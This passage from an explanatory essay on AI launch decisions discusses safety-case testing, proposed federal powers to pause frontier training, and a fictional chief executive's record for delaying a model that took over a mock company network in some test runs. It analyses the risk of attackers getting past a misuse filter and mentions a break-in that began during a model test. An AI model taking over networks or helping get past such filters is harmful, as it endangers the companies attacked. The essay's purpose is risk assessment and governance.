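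In one test, she receives a plausible AI-written text with a planted error. The error might be a claim that the model would fail against about 92% of companies because it failed in 37 of 40 runs. All 40 runs used the same mock network, so they provide little evidence of how results vary between networks. In another test, she defends the safety case without help from an AI.

The method also clarifies the argument about the password. No real company's network exactly matches the mock one, but a simplification can be useful if it is "true enough" for the decision. Barrett and colleagues would require the safety team to explain why this simplification is true enough. They would also ask whether the case is coherent only because someone has excluded awkward facts, which is a fair question about the three successful runs.

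They tried the method by playing roles at a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. Using the method changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. This is encouraging, but the people judging the method had helped design it. They have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers, so nobody knows whether the tests are practical or can distinguish understanding from good preparation. A single planted error would be a crude measure, since the medical journal's reviewers noticed only about a quarter of the errors planted for them. A chief executive who fully understands a danger may still launch. No developer is known to have adopted the method.

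### Should a federal body decide when training must pause?

All of these arrangements take time, so a company that skips them can launch sooner. Amodei wants a law that would bind every frontier developer. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that he wanted compulsory testing. Two days later, the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. He returned to the idea in November with a more detailed plan.

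Under that plan, an agency would set capability thresholds, and a developer whose model exceeded one without matching safety improvements could not keep training or deploying it. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested giving this power to the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Amodei prefers such pauses to limits on computing power because they reward companies for making their technology safer. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and the agency could extend that wait.

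Such a law could supply the penalty that competing companies need to keep a promise to wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, which is the largest gap in the plan. Without them, nobody can tell whether the law would have stopped any model released in 2026.

Critics also worry about handing officials so much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. The hurried recall of Fable 5 makes this objection serious. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures. These should at least include published thresholds, written reasons, a quick appeal, and a pause that ends unless officials renew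 it on new evidence. Le Pogam also fears that the largest companies will write rules that keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which would protect a start-up like Argil but not one trying to catch up with Anthropic.

An agency might also wait too long. The public will blame it for a disaster it failed to prevent, but people whom a delayed model would have helped may never know what they missed. Because the pauses would apply only to models above a threshold, existing models could stay on the market, so the loss would be much smaller than in a general slowdown. The agency could also be required to publish an estimate of the benefits lost to each pause.

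The objection that a delay would help foreign rivals depends partly on the size of the American lead. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every generation lost the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would last between two and six generations. This probably overstates the loss, because safety work and smaller projects could continue during the wait. Amodei would also keep chips from China and limit its remote use of data centres. Even so, a wait that an agency can extend indefinitely would eventually need some agreement with China.

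Others think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that his bill would stop the development of advanced systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The bill would put the burden of proof on developers, but it would let a future Congress prolong the pause by not funding the department.

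A law's wording can also defeat its purpose. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

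Despite these problems, a narrow power to pause training looks better than leaving everything to the companies or letting officials improvise again. Congress should settle the thresholds and the appeal process before the power takes effect, because they will be much harder to negotiate during an emergency.

### The Friday decision, written down

The invented chief executive has no such law to rely on, but she can record her decision before anyone presses her to change it. She had hoped that a firm that audits networks would report by Friday, but it needs more time to search its records of 60 well-run companies. Her record might read:

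| Entry | What she writes |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | The general launch will not happen on Tuesday. Twelve vetted network-security firms will get access that day for 14 days. It then ends unless I renew it. |
| Claim | The model cannot take over a well-run company network without expert help. I don't yet accept this. |
| Strongest defeater | Well-run networks contain stray passwords too, so the 3 successes in 40 runs show what the model would do outside. |
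| Reason | My advisers put the chance of a serious fault between 1% and 10%. Over that range, my worst regret is about 7 if I wait and 38 if I launch. |
| Dissent | The safety lead would launch on Tuesday with the misuse filter on. The outside tester thinks even rare stray passwords are too many, because attackers can try thousands of networks. |
| What I don't understand | How easily an attacker could get past the filter. This doesn't matter much for the twelve firms, but a general launch would depend on it. |
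| What would change my answer | I will launch if the auditors find a reachable stray password in at most 1 of the 60 networks and the tester can't get past the filter in ten working days. I will also reconsider if someone shows that a rival's model would cause most of the same harm anyway. |
| Review | Friday, two weeks from today. A new launch date needs a new decision. |

The limit of 1 in 60 is strict but can be met. The auditors' result will permit a launch about 88% of the time if 1% of well-run networks have a reachable stray password, but only about 1% of the time if 10% do.

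In the dissent, the tester explains why the filter matters too. The mock network always contained the password, and the model used it in 7.5% of runs. If 1% of real networks contain such a password, the model would take over about 1 in 1,300 networks. An attacker who got past the filter and tried 1,000 networks would still have about a 53% chance of taking over at least one.

If an investor calls to complain about the delay, the chief executive can check the complaint against her list. The list doesn't include a falling share price, and it includes a rival's launch only if someone can show what the rival's model does.
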